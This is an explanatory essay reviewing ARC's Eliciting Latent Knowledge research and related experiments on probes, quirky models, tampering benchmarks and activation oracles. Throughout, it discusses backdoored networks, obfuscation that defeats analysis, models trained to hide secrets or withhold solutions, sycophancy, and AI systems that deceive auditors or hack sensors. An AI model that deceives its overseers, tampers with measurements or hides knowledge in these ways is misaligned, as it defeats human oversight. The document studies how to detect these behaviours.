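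Even if it is true, much of ELK remains unsolved. It would guarantee that a short enough explanation exists, but not that anyone could find it during training. It also concerns one property of circuits, not the behaviour of trained networks. And it doesn't solve the selection problem, because explaining why a diamond appears safe doesn't determine which mechanisms in the explanation count as the diamond *being* safe. ARC's rule with ε was an attempt to identify those mechanisms.

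### Telling mechanisms apart

Christiano suggested backdoors as a simple test of whether anyone could distinguish two mechanisms. An attacker trains a network to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to output large numbers when an input contains a hidden trigger. The defender sees an input with a large output and has to decide whether the trigger caused it. Christiano expected this to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. He would have become meaningfully more optimistic if defenders reliably won even when they had to commit to a method before the attacker inserted the backdoor.

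Mallen and Belrose (2023) tried anomaly detection on "quirky" language models, which they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their detector achieved an AUROC of 94%, meaning it would rank a random untruthful case as more anomalous than a random truthful one 94% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried more kinds of detectors and found that they detected anomalies well on some tasks.

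These results are encouraging evidence that different mechanisms leave different traces in a network. But the detectors looked for unusual internal features and did not explain why the model gave its answers, so the experiments did not test ARC's method.

### Explanations that are hard to find

In 2024, ARC published theoretical work on backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. In such games, the attacker could hide the structure of a whole network with indistinguishability obfuscation, the cryptographic technique behind the scrambled human simulator. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, this would make the usual ways of analysing a finished network hopeless in the worst case.

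ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains. Whenever training adds some structure to the network, such as a chemical fact or a rule of thumb about Go, a program would add it to the explanation, so the program would never have to decipher the finished network. This approach only helps developers who can monitor the training, and ARC has not yet worked out how to recognize new structure or write it down.

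Finding explanations could be infeasible even if nobody has deliberately hidden anything. In 2022, Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them was impossible. But he noted that in the known hard cases, gradient descent probably couldn't learn the direct translator even if developers had all the right labels, so any solution to ELK might fail in those cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* similarly argued that whatever obstructs ARC's plans is likely to obstruct mechanistic interpretability too. Both points suggest that switching to another method might not avoid the difficulty.

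### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) argued that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. An explanation of GPT-2 has to accept that pairing as a brute fact, because it can't include the history of American politics.

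But if an explanation can include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to". That would defeat the purpose, because the model might be behaving nicely only to deceive them. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to allow the fact about Obama and exclude the one about good behaviour.

At the time, ARC hoped that a well-chosen loss function would direct the search towards whatever most needed explaining. Matolcsi doubted this too. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both, a program that scores better for deeper explanations might use up its resources deriving Newton's theory before it explains anything about deception.

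He also sees a problem with explanations that refer to goals. People explain why a shop has food by saying that the staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full, and it is hard to explain a world full of people and AIs without mentioning goals. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or hacks the cameras.

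In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that its plans had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a network's computation, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data the network receives. A method that prefers simple facts could accept "Obama follows Barack", which is a simple fact about data, but would not assume "the model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the network and would describe all the structure that training had produced in it, so ARC would no longer need to decide which behaviours to explain.

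This is a good answer to the objection about brute facts, but it relies on a much more ambitious goal. The researcher acknowledged this. They expected that if ARC failed, it would probably also fail in simple settings where everything is computation and outside data doesn't matter. That would make the failure easier to recognize. The researcher also agreed that if an AI builds another AI, people will be unsure whether the new one is safe, and said that ARC's methods could not guarantee its safety.

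### ARC's work in 2026

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center set itself a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* described as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. It is a poor way to find rare disasters, because a network that fails once in a billion cases will probably show no failures in a million tests.

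ARC instead wants "mechanistic" estimates, made without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Among the numbers from 1 to 8, only 1, 4 and 6 do (1 has none, and repeated factors count separately). Someone who treated these eight numbers as a sample would estimate 37.5%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that each number has a 50% chance, independently of the others, so the eight known cases barely move the answer from 50%. If that presumption were wrong, ARC would expect someone to be able to explain why and correct the estimate.

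The new hypothesis of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate outputs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported such a method for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. The method approximates the distribution of the numbers in each layer from the distribution in the previous layer, without running the network on any input. It beat sampling when the layers were wide. ARC also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks.

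These networks have random parameters, so training has not given them any knowledge to elicit. ARC called the result an early step and was working on trained networks. For those, the method would need advice about the structure that training had added. In the long term, ARC hopes to estimate how often a trained network would cause a catastrophe, and to train the network until the estimate is low enough.

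Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of this plan. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC has mostly deprioritized it, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though some at ARC remain optimistic. Setting it aside leaves the original SmartVault question open. Before a program can estimate how often the diamond will be stolen, someone has to define "stolen" so that hacked cameras can't fake or hide a theft. The same account lists finding "something to align to" as a separate requirement and calls it the most neglected part of the agenda.

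### The forecasts and what happened

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard. They did not find a solution. By November 2022, Christiano thought the core difficulties were defining explanations and finding them automatically, so ARC arguably had a clearer understanding of why the problem was hard.

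Christiano forecast a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. ARC did change its main approach in that time, but the new approach developed an idea from the original report and still lacked its central definition, so progress of that kind probably didn't happen. That doesn't make 25% a bad estimate, since it left a 75% chance of this outcome.

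Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. ARC had no such solution by 2026, but nobody had ruled one out, and the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not cover methods that use a network's internals. Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. This is compatible with Christiano's estimate, because ELK could be solvable even if ARC's plans fail.

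## What experiments on trained models show about readable representations

While ARC looked for a method that would work on any network, other researchers tried to read knowledge directly from trained language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues noted that ARC had framed ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem. They treated it as an empirical problem and hoped to make progress with existing models.

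Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and outputs a number. Researchers usually train probes on labeled examples. CCS uses no labels, so it can't learn people's labeling mistakes. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, the researchers write the question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and run the language model on both texts. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise the final word would be the most obvious difference between the two. The probe takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻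 the probability for the "No" text, training minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, since a probe could otherwise get a perfect score by always giving 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tried this on six language models and ten sets of questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on nine of the ten sets. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal that CCS missed. CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". For each test, the researchers chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which requires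 some knowledge of the right answers.

They also tried to make the models' answers worse by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still represented correct answers when it gave wrong ones. However, the researchers noted that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly, so its accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating wrong answers.

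The CCS loss does not refer specifically to truth, so the method depends on few other features of a model behaving the way truth does. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), Burns argued that there would be few enough of these features for researchers to list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. If he was right, the selection problem would be manageable, since three well-chosen yes-or-no tests can distinguish eight candidates. One candidate might represent what a human viewer would believe, and researchers could rule it out by staging a deception and checking which candidates match the viewer's false belief.

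ARC's breaker had answered staged deceptions with a series of increasingly well-informed observers, each able to see through every trick that people can stage. Burns is in effect betting that real models don't represent such a series. It is therefore reasonable to test readability, and Farquhar and colleagues tested part of it.

### Other people's opinions

The researchers began with a proof that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other binary feature. Suppose h is 1 or 0 for each question, depending on whether the question contains an even number of letters, and a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The same holds for any other feature that is always 1 or 0. The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could compute it. That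 depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so the researchers ran experiments to find out.

Researchers tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, on a 70-billion-parameter language model called Chinchilla. The probe was supposed to find out whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two other methods that don't use labels fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

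Real data rarely contains anything like this, so they next added a character called Alice, whose opinion of the review was also randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. The prompt had described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made it useful for the model to represent her opinion prominently. In a subtler version, Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt never states her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, although the other methods usually gave the right one.

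Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model's activations contained the right answer in a form that could be extracted with a weighted sum. The existence and simplicity claims both held. The methods without labels failed at selection. Alice's opinion corresponds to the viewer's belief in the SmartVault, but anyone can read a film review and label it, whereas the SmartVault's owner can't label the thefts that fooled her.

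Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probe might only have detected whether the prompt repeated "positive" or "negative" or contained one of each. But they rejected Burns's argument, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many people believe, including political groups, cultures, the superstitious and the famous. All these beliefs would be consistent in the way CCS requires. Further consistency checks might rule out "Banana", but not another person's coherent opinions.

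### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues trained their "quirky" models to make known errors in prompts that mentioned Bob and to answer correctly in prompts that mentioned Alice. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject 68. They made 96 of these models from eight language models and twelve sets of questions.

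The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could learn to read either one and fit the labels equally well. This is the ambiguity from ARC's first round, but the researchers could resolve it by testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ.

They measured success by AUROC, here for ranking true statements above false ones. For each probe, they calculated the share of the gap that it recovered:

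(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap.

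The result depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that contained nearly as much information as the best one. ARC's penalty on downstream variables rested on a similar idea. The breaker's counterexample of a careful thief would defeat both, because a network can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true.

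CCS was attractive because researchers could also train it on hard questions, for which they had no labels, but doing so made it perform worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. The larger, more varied set of unlabeled examples apparently gave CCS more features to find besides the truth.

These are some of the best results for readable knowledge. The correct answer remained almost as easy to read in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. But the models had learned most of the relevant facts before a short period of further training introduced Bob and his errors. The results might be quite different for a network whose training had never favored representing the answer in human terms.

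### Diamonds in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of ARC's diamond example. Each case is a short Python program in which a vault, represented by a list, starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". For example, a robber might replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, while other code changes the vault so that it always reports the right shine and description.

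The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the code. The detector had to rank cases where the diamond was there above cases where all three measurements had been faked. It had 5,000 trusted examples, generated from simple actions that never fake the measurements, and 20,000 others without correct labels, of which 10% were successful fakes.

One of their detectors uses failed tampering. If a robber fakes the diamond's hardness but forgets its shine, the measurements disagree, so anyone can tell that something is wrong without knowing where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to recognize these cases and hoped it would also react to successful tampering. ARC's first round did not consider getting labels this way, though the method requires failed attempts to resemble successful ones inside the network.

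On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but Roger and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of how close these came to a probe trained on the true labels. Results on the three other datasets were more mixed. One dataset used stories about an AI with a profit target, and in some of them the AI plans to deceive the auditor. A probe trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance, because something that indicated success in those simple stories was more common in the fakes. On another dataset, of computer programs that passed their tests but might still be faulty, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

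The successful fakes also came from a fixed list of actions. Nobody searched for fakes that a detector would miss, as the SmartVault's planner would. Roger and colleagues recommended such a search as a further test.

### Asking about activations in plain language

Recent work gives more evidence that people can extract knowledge from language models, in some cases without access to their internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of a model's responses about a case to infer a single underlying belief, then tested how well that belief predicted the model's other responses. In the most capable models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. These results are encouraging for extracting knowledge that already guides a model's behavior, but a belief inferred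 from responses can't include anything that none of the responses reflect.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained something much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt with a few placeholder symbols followed by a question, and add the activations at the positions of the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at one of these positions and v is the activation from the other model, the new value is

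h + |h| × v/|v|,

where the bars stand for a vector's length. Scaling v this way gives every activation the same weight relative to the oracle's own, wherever it came from.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the other model has received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end processor, so an approach like this might meet ARC's requirement that a reporter add little to the computation needed for training.

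Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, twenty models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the models followed a hidden instruction in their prompt without revealing it, and the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had never seen activations from a model with a secret, so they generalized well beyond their training, but they still missed the secret word about four times in five. On one of the three tests, they did worse than a method that used only the models' outputs, which made the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

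These results support the existence claim more than the simplicity claim. Mallen and colleagues' probes needed one weight for each activation in a layer, whereas an activation oracle is a language model with billions of parameters. It can do a lot of its own reasoning, and some of its answers may come from that reasoning.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identified a problem of this kind, which it called text inversion. An oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text the other model was reading, and then answer from that text. For example, if the text is a review that calls a film dull and much too long, the oracle can work out that the review is negative without finding any judgment the other model made. The human simulator does something very similar when it extracts the footage from the predictor and answers as a viewer would. An oracle that answers from the reconstructed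 text can score as well as one that reads the model's conclusions, as long as the answer follows from the text.

The secret-word test is fairly well protected against text inversion, because the word doesn't appear in the text. The hidden-instruction test is less clearly protected, because the prompt contains the instruction in an encoded form that an oracle might reconstruct and decode, although Karvonen and colleagues thought that nobody could recover any of the secrets from the prompt alone.

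### Selection with a stronger distraction

The most direct recent evidence on selection is discouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because truth was often the most prominent thing for a method to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tested a range of methods on the Llama 3.1 language models. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for an easy task, such as comparing two numbers.

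In one experiment, the methods had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers randomly chose one of two solutions to alter. Most methods lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when the solution's grammatical tense was changed, less than 5 when extra punctuation was added, and more than 10 when the prompt instead mentioned that a character agreed with the solution. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect with CCS in 2023, and this experiment also found it in methods trained on labelled easy questions.

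A second experiment used politicians' statements and similar claims, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except certain combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

Rare events also caused difficulty. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. Only a probe trained on the easy number comparisons scored above 0.75 AUROC, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Successful tampering would presumably also be rare among a SmartVault's plans, at least until a planner started to search for it.

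The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer, every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. ARC would let a reporter answer "ambiguous" when a question has no clear answer, but these methods did little to identify such questions.

Canavan and colleagues combined many probes, hoping that at least one would track the truth. They weighted the probes by how well they agreed with one another or how they did on easy questions. This helped with some distractions but did not solve the problem reliably. ARC's emergency plan also relied on many reporters, but ARC would have acted on a warning from any single one. The experiment shows that a large group of probes can track the same wrong feature, but because of this difference it doesn't refute ARC's plan.

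Their main practical concern was that people would use such a method where they had no correct answers to check it against, so a probe that had found political leaning or a viewer's opinion could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### Describing a better judge

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to avoid searching for a readout. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to every training example, with details such as how easily the evaluator can be misled. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt and hope the model will answer accordingly. This resembles the prize-contest idea of training a reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators.

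In their arithmetic experiment, a user proposes the answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model judges whether it is right. The model gets a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one, where s represents how suggestible the evaluator is. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. Afterwards, the researchers set s to 0, a value the model had never seen. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without that information. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the stated value, but in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

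The reward makes this easier than it first appears, because rejecting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it whenever s is below 1. The model therefore received many training examples in which honesty earned more, and had to extend what it had learned from an evaluator with s = 0.5 to one with s = 0. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model that couldn't see it would earn the same average reward for accepting wrong answers as for rejecting them, which may explain why the model without descriptions accepted about half.

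Harris and colleagues could provide those honest examples because they know how to add. In ARC's hard case, even the most careful evaluator in training can be fooled in ways nobody has noticed. A model told to imagine an ideal evaluator might then imitate one slightly more careful than any it has seen, as ARC's breaker argued in the contest. Since the method trains only on behaviour, it also offers no new way around the theorem of Friedl and colleagues.

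A second experiment trained models on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the descriptions. The original model, before any training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the descriptions offset only part of the drop caused by that training.

### Easy tests and hard cases

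How much each experiment can reveal about ARC's hard cases depends partly on whether the experimenters knew the answers they were trying to elicit, and partly on whether the model's outputs already relied on knowing those answers. A model is more likely to store something in a convenient form if it regularly has to express it in words.

| Experiment | Did the experimenters know the answers? | Did the knowledge already affect the output? |
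|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | Usually, since direct questions worked nearly as well |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes | Unclear, because the experiments scored probes and not the model's answers |
| Mallen and colleagues | Yes | Yes in Alice's prompts, but not reliably in Bob's |
| Roger and colleagues | Yes, but they withheld them from the detectors | Probably, though they had no simple way to confirm it |
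| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes, because researchers had planted the secrets | Yes, in hints and other behaviour |
| Canavan and colleagues | Yes, but they withheld them from most methods | Partly, since some methods simply prompted the model |
| Harris and colleagues, arithmetic | Yes | Partly, since the original model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers |
| ARC's hard case | No | It affects the forecast footage, but no answer in words |

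The first column is the same for every experiment because, as Mallen and colleagues pointed out, researchers couldn't measure their progress on questions that human experts couldn't answer. The usual solution, known as sandwiching, is to choose questions that experts can answer, give the method help only from people who can't, and then have the experts check the results. Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones is a version of this.

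Sandwiching can test whether a method generalizes beyond its labels, but only on questions whose answers experts can state or recognize. The facts this excludes are the most likely to have complicated readouts, so sandwiching leaves out many of the cases in which ARC expected the simplicity claim to fail.

Nearly all of the models in these experiments also learned from human writing. Training a model to predict what people write strongly encourages it to represent diamonds, robbers and film reviews much as people do, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Readable concepts in a language model are therefore only weak evidence about the SmartVault's predictor, which learns from footage and actuator commands and might never need to describe a diamond. For the same reason, language models may be an unusually easy test of the simplicity claim. They may also be an unusually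 hard test of the selection claim, because a model that predicts many different authors benefits from representing what each of them believes.

This makes it possible to say more exactly what success and failure in easy cases imply. Suppose someone gives a new method a 20% chance of working in ARC's hard cases. If it would work there, it has a 95% chance of passing an easy test, and if it wouldn't, it still has a 60% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the 20% to

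(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%,

while a failure lowers it to about 3%. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend much on them. Any method good enough for the hard cases should find the easy ones simple, and many methods that pass the easy ones will still fail later. The failures that Canavan and colleagues found are therefore more informative about ARC's problem than the successes of Mallen and colleagues, although a method could also fail an easy test for reasons specific to language models.

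The successes matter more to someone who rejects the worst-case standard. They show that gradient descent has repeatedly produced networks in which a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover familiar facts, even when the network's output is wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to use probes, alongside other methods, to check a language model's answers about ordinary subjects. But these results are poor grounds for trusting a probe about a plan that no expert understands.

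Researchers are now making the tests harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to withhold solutions in a task about software vulnerabilities. The model resisted the elicitation methods the researchers tried, and they considered it a substantially harder test than earlier ones. But its written reasoning still showed evidence of the solution it withheld. The test is hard because the model was trained to hide something it can express in words, whereas ARC worried about knowledge that needs no hiding because it was never in human terms.

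A test closer to that worry could use the Game of Life. Researchers could train a network to predict the number of live cells in each block of a large grid, without giving it a label for gliders. They would know from the simulation where every glider was. Another team, who could see only the counts and the network's activations, would then try to build a reporter for gliders. If simple probes succeeded on many such worlds, including ones whose objects had long and irregular patterns, that would be much better evidence for the simplicity claim than more results from film reviews.
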